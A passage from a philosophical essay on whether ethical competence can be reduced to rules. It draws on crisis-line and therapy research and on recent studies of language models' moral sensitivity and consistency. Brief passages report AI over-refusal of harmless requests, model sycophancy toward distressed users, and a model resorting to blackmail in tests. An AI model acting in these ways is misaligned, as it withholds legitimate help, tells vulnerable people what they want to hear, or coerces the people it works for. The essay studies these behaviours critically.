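Something else about therapists does seem to matter, since some get consistently better results than others. Power and colleagues report that researchers attribute this more to interpersonal skills and attitudes than to technique. In 2009, Timothy Anderson and colleagues tested the idea with 25 therapists who had treated 1,141 clients at a university counselling centre. The therapists watched video clips of difficult clients and responded as they would in a session, and raters scored the responses for qualities such as warmth and empathy.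 Clients of the therapists who scored higher improved more. The therapists also rated their own social skills in a questionnaire, but these ratings did not predict how their clients fared.

The study included only 25 therapists, and the good ones may have differed in other ways. Still, this is the kind of result that defenders of uncodifiability would hope for. What therapists said in the moment to an angry or withdrawn person predicted their success, and no therapist can look up what to say while the person is waiting.

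### What happens on crisis lines

Skill in the moment is not enough on crisis lines, so even kind volunteers need rules. For *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), the psychologist Brian Mishara and his colleagues listened in on 2,611 calls to 14 centres in the 1-800-SUICIDE network. They found that the help varied greatly from centre to centre.

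*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) summarises the results for 1,431 of the calls. Helpers did not ask 50.5 per cent of callers whether they were thinking about suicide, although the callers had dialled a number that spelled "suicide". In 15.6 per cent of calls the helper fell below minimum standards, for example by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. Twice the researchers sent emergency help themselves because the helper hadn't sent it to a caller in immediate danger.

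Some of these failures are failures of decency that no protocol would cure, but others are the kind that protocols are meant to prevent. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) reports that at eight centres, helpers began an emergency rescue in only 37.9 per cent of cases in which the caller had done something to end their life just before ringing. Helpers may have had good reasons not to in some of the other cases, but practice also varied considerably between centres, and a caller's chance of getting an ambulance shouldn't depend on which centre answers. Partly because of these findings, the network concluded that it needed an explicit policy.

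There is some evidence that shared standards help. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a later study of 241 calls to ten hotlines in California. Helpers at centres that belonged to the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77 per cent of calls, compared with 52 per cent at the others, and their callers were more likely to become less distressed. The centres weren't assigned to the network at random, so better-run centres may have been more likely to join.

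Mishara's monitors also found that callers' moods improved more when the helper was supportive and made good contact with them. Empathy and respect were associated with better results. But *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* cites figures from Mishara's research in which callers' suicidal urgency fell in only 16 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 76 per cent and rose in 8 per cent.

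Callers are more positive. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 people who had rung the American national line while suicidal, on average 13 days after the call, for *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*. Nearly 98 per cent said the call had helped, and 88 per cent said it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least a little. About 41 per cent had thought about suicide since the call.

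The callers also rated what the counsellor had done in three areas: connection, such as listening and making the caller feel less alone; working on the problem together; and safety, which included helping the caller talk about suicide and find ways to stay safe. High ratings in each area went with all the good outcomes, including fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards. The researchers reduced the connection scale to four points, and each extra point went with roughly double the odds that a caller would say the call had helped a lot rather than a little.

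Actions that are easier to check did less well. Of the callers who had made a plan with the counsellor for future crises, 73 per cent said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57 per cent of callers without a plan. But having a plan made no clear difference to whether suicidal thoughts came back. About half of the callers received a referral to mental health services, which made no clear difference to any measured outcome.

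This result supports judgement less strongly than it seems to. It appears to favour judgement because a supervisor could tick "gave referral" on a form, whereas "made the caller feel less alone" depends on the caller. But callers who felt grateful may have given their counsellors high marks for everything, and the average score for connection was almost 14 out of 15. The counsellors also didn't invite callers who needed emergency services to take part, so the study leaves out the people for whom a strict procedure matters most. Safety, which includes the questions a protocol would require, did about as well as working on the problem together.

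### Whether training and experience help

One trial suggests that training can improve calls without improving connection. In *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training*, Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013) studied a two-day workshop called ASIST at 17 centres. The centres received the workshop in random order, so the researchers could compare counsellors who had taken it with those still waiting. Monitors silently listened to 1,507 calls from suicidal people.

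By the end of the call, people who had spoken to a trained counsellor seemed less depressed, overwhelmed and suicidal, and more hopeful, than people who had spoken to an untrained one. The largest difference was in how suicidal they seemed. Hoffberg and colleagues give an odds ratio of 1.74, so if half the callers to untrained counsellors improved on this measure, about 63 per cent of callers to trained ones would. This is some of the best evidence in the field, but the field is poor. They judged 80 per cent of crisis-line studies to be at high risk of bias.

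According to SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a summary of the trial, counsellors trained in the workshop were no more likely than others to show empathy or establish rapport. But they kept callers on the line longer, and they more often explored callers' reasons for living, their mixed feelings about dying, and which friends or relatives could support them. The better results were associated with these changes. A trainer can put all of these on a list. Asking a desperate man what he would miss takes tact, but a counsellor first has to think of asking, and a rule can make sure she does.

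The workshop did not lead counsellors to assess suicide risk more thoroughly. Both trained and untrained counsellors too often left out questions about current plans and past attempts. Knowing a rule and practising it for two days was apparently not enough to make people follow it.

J. Randall Curtis and his colleagues tried to train manner more directly. In a trial published in 2013, they randomly assigned 472 trainee doctors and nurse practitioners to either eight sessions of practice with actors playing seriously ill patients and their families, or their usual education. The training made no significant difference to how patients and families rated the trainees' communication, and patients of the trained group reported slightly more symptoms of depression. The trial didn't establish why. Perhaps these patients had understood bad news that others missed, or perhaps the trainees raised painful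 subjects without enough skill to help with the distress that followed.

Experience doesn't reliably improve judgement either. Simon Goldberg and his colleagues (2016) followed 170 therapists, who saw more than 6,500 patients between them, for almost five years on average. The therapists' results got very slightly worse over time overall, though a minority of therapists improved. The finding fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need clear feedback to develop sound intuitions.

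Comparing these studies is risky because monitors assessed the crisis calls, while patients assessed Curtis's trainees. But together they give reason to doubt that helpers can be left to develop judgement through practice. Many will develop it slowly or not at all, and people will call them in the meantime.

### Moral reasons to follow a rule

Rules may also deserve respect for reasons unrelated to average results. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), discusses a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy customers. The ban keeps out a quiet old spaniel that would sleep under the table, and it lets in a man who shouts into his phone. A waiter who admitted the spaniel would serve the ban's purpose better than one who enforced it. But if waiters may do this whenever they see fit, the restaurant no longer has a rule about dogs and is only asking them to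 prevent annoyance.

Schauer accepts that following a rule will sometimes give the wrong result, but it can still be the better policy if people make more mistakes when they try to spot the exceptions. Suppose "Ask every caller about suicide" is the wrong thing to do in 5 calls out of 100. A volunteer who uses her discretion recognises 4 of those 5, but she also wrongly skips the question in 10 of the other 95. She makes 11 mistakes, whereas she would have made 5 by following the rule. Her mistakes may also be worse, since an unnecessary question causes some awkwardness, while skipping a necessary one may lead to a death. Discretion could be the better policy if she were better at spotting exceptions, or if unnecessary questions did more harm.

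Rules also make helpers predictable and accountable. A supervisor can listen to a recording of a helpline call and establish whether the volunteer asked about suicide, whereas two supervisors might disagree about whether she was tactful. A rule to ask every caller also protects people she would otherwise overlook. She may think of suicidal people as tearful, and so not ask a man who is dry and joking. She wouldn't notice this bias, because each decision not to ask would feel like a judgement about that particular caller.

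Jeremy Reid argues for rules on the grounds that people deceive themselves in this way. In *Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions*, he takes from Martha Nussbaum four conditions in which people should distrust their own judgement: when they are short of time, short of information, morally immature, or likely to be biased. He adds that these conditions often hold for many of us. People rarely become bad by rejecting a moral rule. More often they accept the rule but decide that their case is an exception. Reid imagines a teacher who knows he shouldn't get involved with students, but tells himself that this one is unusually talented and is about to graduate anyway.

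Jobs come with their own rules. We don't want surgeons to consider, case by case, whether other people could make better use of a patient's organs. Reid argues that people in large institutions often can't see enough of the situation to judge when a rule has stopped making sense, and that others rely on them not to try. A lawyer who thinks a loophole is unjust may do best to use it for her client and campaign to close it afterwards.

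The argument so far is about imperfect people, and McDowell could accept all of it, because his virtuous person doesn't lack moral maturity. But Reid means his absolute prohibitions for fully virtuous people too, who don't treat a rule such as the one against torture as a rule of thumb they have outgrown. When following such a rule seems to lead to disaster, they look harder for another way out and remember that the disaster is uncertain. Torturing a prisoner is certainly cruel, but it may not produce the truth about the bomb.

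This is persuasive about how good people think, but it supports something slightly weaker than an absolute rule. Reid says that such acts are wrong because of how our world works, not as a matter of logic, and he dismisses invented cases in which a vicious act prevents a war. Someone could answer that the rule then has exceptions that never come up. The difference hardly matters to a person who needs guidance, because she does best not to look for an exception that will never arise in her lifetime.

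A particularist can accept most of this without giving up particularism. Dancy denies that moral judgement depends on principles, but "Ask every caller about suicide" is a practical rule like "Check your mirrors before you pull out", not a moral principle in the relevant sense. A thoughtful volunteer knows that she is tired, that she is bad at guessing who is at risk, and that asking has little downside, so she has reason to adopt a policy of asking everyone. On this view, she uses her judgement to choose the rule, and the rule isn't what makes it right to ask.

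The reply is sound but incomplete. A policy protects the volunteer only if she follows it even when it looks wrong. If she reconsiders it during each call, including the joking man's, the bias will affect her judgement again. So a sensible particularist will sometimes have to follow a rule against her own reading of the case. She can call this good judgement about the limits of her judgement, and she may be right, but during the call she will act just as a believer in rules would.

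### Asking, and how to ask

A part of helping suits a rule when people mostly go wrong by leaving it out, almost anyone can tell whether they have done it, and doing it unnecessarily does little harm. Asking directly about suicide meets all three conditions. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed thirteen studies in 2014, and none found that asking led to a significant increase in suicidal thoughts, though people often worry that the question might put the idea into someone's head. The rule is also useful outside crisis lines. If Ben said on the walk to the station that everyone would be better off without him, Anna should ask him whether he is thinking of killing himself rather than try to work out from his tone whether he meant it.

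Rules also work well when a caller has already acted, since the helper has no time to think and delay can be fatal. The short list of things never to say is another good subject for a rule. The results of the ASIST trial make it reasonable to require helpers to raise a caller's reasons for living and the people who could support them, though helpers should be free to choose the moment. The evidence for requiring a referral in every call is much weaker.

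Protocols do worse when they treat people who want different things the same way. In *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, staff who use a set procedure for making safety plans with callers said that how well it worked depended a great deal on the caller. Some people ring regularly for company, without any thoughts of suicide, and one staff member said they use the line "almost like we're their friends". It is still worth taking a moment to ask these callers about suicide, but going through a full safety plan on every call would probably discourage them from ringing.

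A script can also put callers off before it helps them. *Put your personality into the call*, a study of Australian men who had used crisis lines, found that the men wanted warmth and authenticity from the start, and that some gave up on the call when they didn't get it. Callers can hang up at any time, so a bad start is harder to recover from than in a consulting room, where the counsellor may have another forty minutes.

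A helpline volunteer can follow a rule that requires asking about suicide and still ask badly. Suppose a woman rings to say that her landlord is evicting her and that she can't see the point of anything any more. A volunteer who cuts in with "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" while typing the woman's postcode has done what the protocol requires. Another lets her finish, says that it sounds frightening, and then asks, "When you say you can't see the point, are you thinking about killing yourself?" The rule ensures that both volunteers ask, but not that they ask with care. A supervisor could add "Don't type while you ask", but the first volunteer may still sound distracted.

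## Whether a machine that learns from examples can have this competence

A supervisor may be unable to write down how to ask about suicide with care, but can still play new volunteers recordings of people who do it well. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn from examples. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge amount of human writing. Further training rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. Nobody has to write a list of rules for comforting someone. If a system trained like this could reliably do what Anna does, its skill wouldn't have come from moral rules, but it would be stored as weights in a file that anyone could copy.

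### Skills stored as numbers

From the late 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that moral skill is learned pattern recognition, and that brains and artificial neural networks learn to recognise patterns in similar ways. He illustrated this with a small network that recognises emotions in pictures of faces. It has 4,096 input cells, each connected to 80 cells in a middle layer, which makes 327,680 connections. The middle layer connects to five output cells, one for each emotion. Every connection has a weight that strengthens or weakens its signal, and training changes the weights until a happy face activates the "happiness" cell.

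This network learns from examples, without being told that a smile suggests happiness. Churchland thought that people learn to hear evasion in a voice, win someone's trust or head off a quarrel in much the same way, as experience adjusts the connections between their brain cells. His network does far less. Flykt and colleagues found that the ability to name the emotion in a face is a poor guide to whether someone understands a person who smiles while describing a bad day.

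But the network does show that an ability can be recorded even when it can't be stated as rules. Its designer may be unable to say how it recognises fear, yet the list of weights records the ability completely. Anyone who copies the list into an identical network gives that network the same ability. A clerk who had never seen a face could apply the weights with pencil and paper, though at ten seconds per multiplication, one photograph would take about 38 days of continuous work.

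The clerk is a problem for the claim that ethics cannot be codified. If a network had complete ethical competence, its weights and the instructions for using them would seem to be a finite set of rules that he could apply without having that competence. A defender of the claim can answer that a rule prescribes what to do in every case of a stated kind, such as when a friend is grieving, whereas "Multiply the signal from cell 12 by 0.3" doesn't mention friends or grief. This reply is fair, but it leaves only the narrower claim that nobody can capture a kind person's knowledge in the terms people use to think about kindness.

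A competent network would therefore count against claim (b), that no finite set of rules covers all cases, if "rules" includes any finite record of what to do. It would also support the view that moral judgements follow some learnable pattern. Claim (d), that a complete description wouldn't give its reader the ability, would still be true of people but not of machines, which can acquire an ability by loading a file.

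### Graff's case against both kinds of machine

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) argues that neither programmed rules nor training is likely to give a machine full moral competence. Following McDowell, Martha Nussbaum and others, Graff holds that moral competence requires moral sensitivity, a practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how.

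Graff describes a care robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. If he refuses, should the robot tell his family? A programmer could write a rule that the robot should tell them whenever refusing might be fatal. But the right answer also depends on whether the man can still make his own decisions and whether his family is overbearing. The programmer could add "if the family is appropriately concerned", but then the robot would need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and much else.

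Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, make a similar argument about any rule given to a machine. They draw an analogy with the flying wedge, an early American football tactic in which players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. It broke no rule, but it was dangerous and made the game dull, so the sport banned it. The rulebook had never mentioned skill or flair, although the game was designed to encourage them. A machine that is good at finding ways to reach a goal may similarly find one that obeys every rule but defeats their purpose.

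This is a good argument against giving a machine nothing but rules. But football players also work from an incomplete rulebook, and they usually manage because they have a sense of what the game is for. So it matters whether training can give a machine a similar sense.

Graff doubts that we could ever be confident that a machine trained on examples had this competence. Any finite set of examples can be continued in many ways, as it could for Wittgenstein's pupil. People tend to continue it in the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing that machines lack. Suppose a patient mustn't eat gluten, and a robot learns to stop him from buying bread. When gluten-free bread goes on sale, the robot may stop him from buying that too, because it has learned to respond to the shape of a loaf. Real networks have made stranger mistakes. One classified a photograph of a panda correctly, but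 labelled it a gibbon after researchers altered the image so slightly that people see no meaningful difference.

Some of Graff's premises fit older systems better than today's language models. Graff says that training supplies only labels such as "this act is wrong", without the explanations people give to children. This is roughly how researchers trained early moral networks, such as one that Guarini built in 2006 from the judgements of 60 students. But language models learn from text full of reasons, apologies and rebukes. Graff also says that we can't correct a network by asking it to imagine someone else's point of view. Anyone can now ask a language model to do this, and a good one will give a sensible answer.

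But the answer is harder to interpret. If Ruth's colleague explained how Sam had heard her and she said "Oh, I see" in a stricken voice, that would be some evidence that she understood. A model trained on human writing might produce the same words whether or not it would do better next time, so Graff is right that we need other evidence that the model understands.

The premise about the information available to a machine is stronger. Graff points out that moral decisions draw on several senses and on shared memories, which are very hard to put into training examples. No training set contains the fact that Anna's silence hurt Ben when his marriage ended. Somebody could tell a machine this in one sentence, but they would first have to realise it mattered.

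Graff accepts that a trained system could in principle do the right thing as often as a good person, or more often. The objection is that we couldn't reliably predict this in advance, so it concerns evidence rather than what machines can do. In the meantime, Graff would consider machines for narrow public tasks where we want impersonal decisions, such as allocating scarce treatment after a disaster. But not every public task is suitable. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of child benefit fraud, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to look at individual cases.

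### Nice teenagers

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, reach a stronger conclusion. They allow, for the sake of argument, that a machine could become as good as a nice teenager, who has decent habits and wants to do right but can't yet tell what an unusual situation calls for. They deny that it could have practical wisdom. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Practical wisdom doesn't consist in following rules or in generalising from past cases.
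2. A machine can act only on rules or on generalisations from its training.
3. So no machine can have practical wisdom.

Groff and Symons illustrate this with conflicts between values. A man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but the band he has wanted to see all his life is playing too far away for him to get back that night. They think some of us would forgive him for going, but they expect a machine to judge, as rigidly as a teenager might, that he must keep his promise. If engineers trained it on examples of keeping promises and of pursuing what matters in life, it would need further training on which should prevail, and then perhaps more on how to rank that value against another.

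The regress, like Ryle's, arises only if every choice requires a separate earlier step. A network can learn from whole cases in which people have already balanced a promise against a lifelong wish, so it doesn't have to learn the two values separately and then learn how to rank them. We can test whether it would balance them well.

Premise 1 is harder to test, because Groff and Symons define practical wisdom as something that regular sequences can't describe. On that definition, no run of good decisions could show that a machine or a person was wise. Groff and Symons accept that their view requires a metaphysics in which the basic facts about agents are their powers rather than regularities in what they do. Someone who doesn't share that metaphysics can say that human wisdom is a very good generalisation from experience, which fits well with Aristotle's remark that wisdom takes years to acquire.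 Groff and Symons explain what one conception of wisdom rules out, but they give little reason to expect that a machine would handle the geraniums badly.

### What models notice in written cases

Recent tests suggest that language models are good at listing what matters in a written case. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then presented the cases again with distractions, such as an emotional anecdote, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. The number of features listed often changed, but the content stayed much the same. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, each model's lists with and without distractions scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69.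 A much smaller model, included to check the measure, fell to about the level of unrelated cases under several distractions.

The test was probably too easy to show much sensitivity. One of the eight models had written the cases, and the researchers favoured cases whose wording scored highest for moral content, so the important features were likely to stand out. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could pass by giving the same generic list every time, and no people took the test for comparison.

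A model that notices the same features won't necessarily reach the same verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected the emotional anecdotes that Kilov's team used for *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, choosing mild ones with almost no bearing on the dilemmas. In their experiments, such distractions could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. The two studies tested different things, but together they suggest that a model may be more consistent in identifying what matters than in deciding what to do.

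A larger project tested reasoning as well as noticing. For *MoReBench* (2025), philosophers and other experts helped produce more than 23,000 criteria for judging analyses of 1,000 moral dilemmas. A criterion might require the analysis to consider everyone the decision affects. An automated judge checked models' analyses against the criteria. Strong models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of them, weighted by importance.

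Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores make the models look worse than they are. Nobody had asked people to write the same analyses, so we don't know whether 70 per cent is good. When they gave models the experts' task of writing criteria, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of what the experts had included. They also used models to find and rewrite criteria that were too specific by the benchmark's own standards. This changed 44 per cent of the criteria and raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

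Both results are less impressive than they look. One small model, with only three billion weights, covered 81.2 per cent of the experts' points, and another small one did better than one of the three leading models. A test that barely distinguishes small models from leading ones may mostly measure knowledge of which considerations people usually mention. Making criteria more general also makes them easier to satisfy. Zhu and Lazar found that the experts' versions often included an extra requirement, such as that the answer do a thing "honestly", and they regard this as poor drafting. They may often be right, but much of the difference between Ruth and a kinder examiner lies in extras like these.

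Zhu and Lazar also compared what each side left out, using the 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed most likely to have made points of their own. The models still made more than twice as many distinct points as the experts. Many of the models' points were about how to reason, for instance by separating facts from assumptions. The experts' extra points were more often about particular consequences, such as damage to someone's career or to a relationship. This is weak evidence because a model sorted the points, but it is what one would expect if the experts paid closer attention to the particular case.

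### Who does the noticing

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on several of these studies, gives the best reason for caution about them. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he claims that models are better than people, including philosophers, at picking out the morally relevant features of written cases. But he adds that whoever summarises a real situation in fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters morally.

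The evening in the pub shows how much work that is. A description might say that Ben answered in a flat voice and held the menu in front of his face. The writer has already left out the music, the people at the next table, the colour of Ben's coat and his order of chips. A model that reads the description and says "He may want to be left alone" has drawn a good conclusion from a short list of clues, but Anna had to find those clues herself.

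Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, makes the same point more formally. An agent's actions depend on its policy for acting and on its estimate of the situation, so two agents with the same policy will act differently if one has misread the situation. Zare identifies practical wisdom mainly with the quality of that estimate, but allows that it also involves deliberation. If so, a written case already provides much of what practical wisdom would otherwise have to supply, because it describes the situation for the agent.

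Researchers have started to use video for this reason. *NoRA* (2026) tests whether models can work out from first-person footage what decision someone faces, which visible facts bear on it and what they should do next. Lazar says the team labelled 190 clips by hand. The team has no human results to compare with the models', and Lazar doesn't think the study supports firm conclusions about how well models reason from what they see. An earlier study of first-person video found that models performed far below human level, though Lazar objects that its multiple-choice questions often had no clear right answer.

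Even a video leaves out what Anna remembers about Ben. It also shows a scene that somebody thought worth filming, whereas people usually have to notice that something is wrong while thinking about something else.

### When the wording changes the answer

People trust Anna partly because she would do much the same thing tomorrow in the same circumstances. Lazar describes a test for a similar coherence in models' preferences. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement, ordered from least to most worth choosing. One might begin with rescuing one stranded hiker and end with rescuing seven. The models put the versions in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. But when they had to choose between each version and an unrelated good, they didn't always choose the better versions more often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence,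 and a model without the further training that makes it an assistant scored 10 per cent.

Choices between abstract statements may not predict what a model does when it has a job. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models the role of an agent that has to act. In one scenario, a company tells its support agent to recommend an upgrade to customers who would benefit from one. The customer is elderly and confused, and has already turned the upgrade down because of the cost. In another, a chemical leak is getting worse, but the agent has been told to wait for legal review. In the last, a customer asks a financial company's agent how it handles personal data, and the agent has been told to send people to a web page instead of answering.

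Libert and colleagues worded each scenario five ways, keeping every morally relevant fact and every number the same. They varied the stakes over five levels and ran each combination 100 times. At the same stakes, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by up to 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Doing well in one scenario didn't predict doing well in the others. On an overall scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the data question.

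The models' choices followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet seemed to weigh the cost to the customer sensibly, recommending the upgrade 96 per cent of the time when it cost very little and 2 per cent of the time when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. But in the data scenario the same model behaved like the teenager Groff and Symons describe, insisting on giving the customer the details even after the legal team had said the company's documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

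Libert and colleagues conclude that these models don't yet have policies coherent enough to align with human values. That conclusion rests on only three invented scenarios, each with a yes-or-no action, and either choice was defensible in the main version of each. People are also sensitive to wording, and no people took this test. The companies have since released stronger models. Still, a person who was merely torn over the upgrade would not switch from almost always recommending it to almost never recommending it because someone had rewritten the instructions. Competence has to be reliable, and these results count strongly against the reliability of the models tested.

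Sometimes, however, wording matters. If Ben says "I'm all right, honestly" instead of "I'm fine", Anna should notice. A competent helper responds to small changes in how a distressed person speaks but not in how somebody else describes the situation, and a machine that receives both as text has to tell them apart.

### Replying to someone in distress

None of these tests requires the model to talk to someone in distress and deal with their reply. If Ben typed "I'm fine" to a chatbot, it would miss his flat voice, which was a better clue than his words. A system that could hear him would have more evidence, but it would still need to know how he usually sounds.

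Machines might overcome the lack of feedback that holds back crisis-line volunteers. Engineers could in principle train a model on thousands of conversations and records of how each caller was doing a month later. Training on which reply people like best is much easier, but a model that learns from approval, like a person who learns from thanks, may come to favour help that people notice. Models have a documented tendency towards sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Libert and colleagues cite research in which sycophancy changed verdicts that should have stayed the same. A sycophantic helper might agree with a despairing man that his family would be better off without him.

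### Training for judgement

Anthropic trains its AI model, Claude, partly on a document called a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and puts more weight on Claude's ethical practice than on its ability to theorise about ethics. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. But it argues that rules can't cover every situation, and that a model taught to follow a rule even where it does no good may learn something worse than the rule. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't what the person needs, might come to care more about covering itself than about the person.

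A related reason, from Lazar, is that as AI agents take on more kinds of work, they will face far too many situations for anyone to list what they should do in each. This restates claim (b) as an engineering problem. It doesn't show that models should do without rules, since a model could also forget to ask a caller about suicide. But a rule to recommend professional help every time is harder to defend, given the weak evidence for referrals on crisis lines.

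Good judgement includes recognising when a rule should give way, as Aristotle said of equity. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali tested whether models can do this by asking them to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, where helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused nearly everything, while xAI's Grok refused very little, even when requests were obviously harmful. Claude and Google's Gemini were better at telling the requests apart, though both still refused too often. Claude's result fits Anthropic's approach, but Google hasn't published how it trains Gemini, so we can't conclude from this comparison that training for judgement made the difference.

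A constitution is itself made of general statements, but it affects a model's conduct largely through training, which is closer to Aristotle's habituation than to studying theory. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, had a model write thousands of examples of conduct that fitted the constitution, trained a small set of extra weights on them, and transferred those weights to another version of the same model. A computer can therefore store the conduct that results from written principles, even if nobody can say exactly how the weights produce it.

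### Competence without character

Suppose a future model passed every test of this kind. It might still lack the settled character that Aristotle thought essential to acting justly. Zare argues that today's language models have no character in this sense. They do have internal states that work somewhat like emotions. When researchers altered the representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, they changed how often it resorted to blackmail in tests. But Zare thinks that emotions belong to a character only if the agent meets three conditions:

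- Something is at stake for the agent itself, as a battery running down would be for a robot that had to keep itself going.
- Its past changes how it feels and acts, and isn't only a record it can look up.
- It has a lasting sense of itself that connects this past to what it values.

Anna's memory of hurting Ben illustrates the condition about the past. A chatbot could store the note "Ben was hurt by silence in the past" and retrieve it when he next writes. Anna remembers this too, but she is also sorry about it, and it has made her quicker to worry about other friends who go quiet. Zare allows that future machines might meet all three conditions, but warns that meeting them wouldn't make a machine good, since a machine with something to lose might protect itself at our expense.

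One reply is that none of this matters if the machine does the right thing. Graff uses the term "functionally moral system" for a machine that isn't a full moral agent but does the right thing reliably enough in some range of situations. Such a system could be competent without being virtuous. If it told Ben the right thing at the right moment, he might still get through the night.

The reply correctly separates virtue from competence, but it can't leave out motivation, which is part of ethical competence too. A machine doesn't need feelings to differ from the fraudster who soothes widows, but it does need something that functions like wanting to do right, so that it keeps acting well when a user flatters it or its instructions push it to act badly. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is knowing what the reasons support, from practical competence, which is acting on them. Most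 of the encouraging results are about analytical competence, while Libert's are closer to practical competence and much less encouraging.

Some kinds of help may also depend on who gives them. McDowell's woman gave up a party to be with her friend, and her giving it up was probably part of the comfort. A chatbot gives up nothing by staying, which hardly matters if Ben needs information about the operation or a way to begin the conversation with his mother. But if he needs to know that somebody would rather be with him than at home, the right words from a machine won't be enough.

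## Whether the skill can be spread across a system or must belong to the agent

Anna could stay with Ben and still get help with what to say. On the way to his mother's house, she might text a friend who is a nurse to ask how to explain the operation, or ask a chatbot how to begin. If the visit goes well, the nurse deserves some of the credit. Hospitals, schools and crisis lines rely on this sort of help, so some philosophers think ethical competence can belong to a whole system and not only to the people in it.

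People who say this may mean three different things:

- Procedures and roles contain the competence. A pharmacy may require a second pharmacist to check every prescription, which protects patients when the first one is careless.
- People and tools share the work of noticing, judging and acting. A teacher sees that a boy has stopped eating lunch, the school's records show that he misses most Mondays, and a social worker decides to visit.
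- The system has a moral quality that none of its members has. Three interviewers may each favour applicants from their own old school, but if they went to different schools, their biases may cancel out and the panel may be fair.

A system can be competent in one of these ways without the others. The pharmacy's rule works only if at least one pharmacist is competent, but the panel could be fair even if none of its interviewers were.

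### Ships, credit cards and speed bumps

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how a navy crew works out where its ship is. Some sailors take bearings on landmarks with sighting instruments, and others plot the bearings on a chart. Hutchins calls this distributed cognition, or thinking spread across several people and their tools. *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* (Heersmink, 2016) compares it with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of distributed morality.

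Floridi gives an example in which one person knows that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and another knows that the garage is empty. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but together they can work it out. Floridi thinks important moral results can similarly come from acts that hardly matter on their own. His example is a credit card that raises money for charity. The bank gives £15 when a customer opens an account, £2.50 if the customer uses it within six months, and 25p for every £100 spent.

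Heersmink objects that the charity's income is only a sum. Ten thousand new accounts raise £150,000 because each one raises £15, whereas the discovery about Jill goes beyond what either person knew. The objection is sound. The example is also weak because the scheme does good without showing any ethical competence, since nobody has to notice or judge anything once the bank has set it up.

Heersmink gives a better example, in which a team of engineers must decide whether to release an air-control system with a small fault. Releasing it could endanger people, but many employees could lose their jobs if the team holds it back. The engineers can correct and persuade one another, so they may reach a better decision than any of them would alone.

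Heersmink argues that tools can also be part of someone's moral thinking, but only if the person and the tool are closely integrated. A woman who lists the pros and cons of a decision, and revises the list as she goes, is doing some of her thinking on paper. An engineer who looks up a professional code gets help from it, but information flows only from the code to the engineer. By this standard, a call script helps a volunteer think without becoming part of her thinking. Heersmink also rejects the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's view that all moral agency is shared between people and technology, which he calls "moral bloat". Anna, for example, can decide whether to put a hand on Ben's arm without any technology.

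Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, describes what tools contribute without calling them agents. He calls them moral factors, a term for anything that helps determine how people behave morally or how well things turn out. A speed bump and a police officer can both slow traffic outside a school, but we can reason only with the officer, and blame only her if she waves a friend through. Alongside the usual ethics of individuals, Brey proposes a structural ethics that studies how people, things and organisations together produce good or bad results. If volunteers on a crisis line fail to ask about suicide, for example, the organisation could put a reminder on the screen as well as urging them to take more care.

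### Whether a friend can be part of one's character

In *The Embedded and Extended Character Hypotheses*, Alfano and Skorburg (2016) argue that a person's character can lie partly outside their body. They start from findings in social psychology that trivial things, such as smells and background noise, affect how well people behave. If surroundings can undermine good conduct, the right surroundings might also support it.

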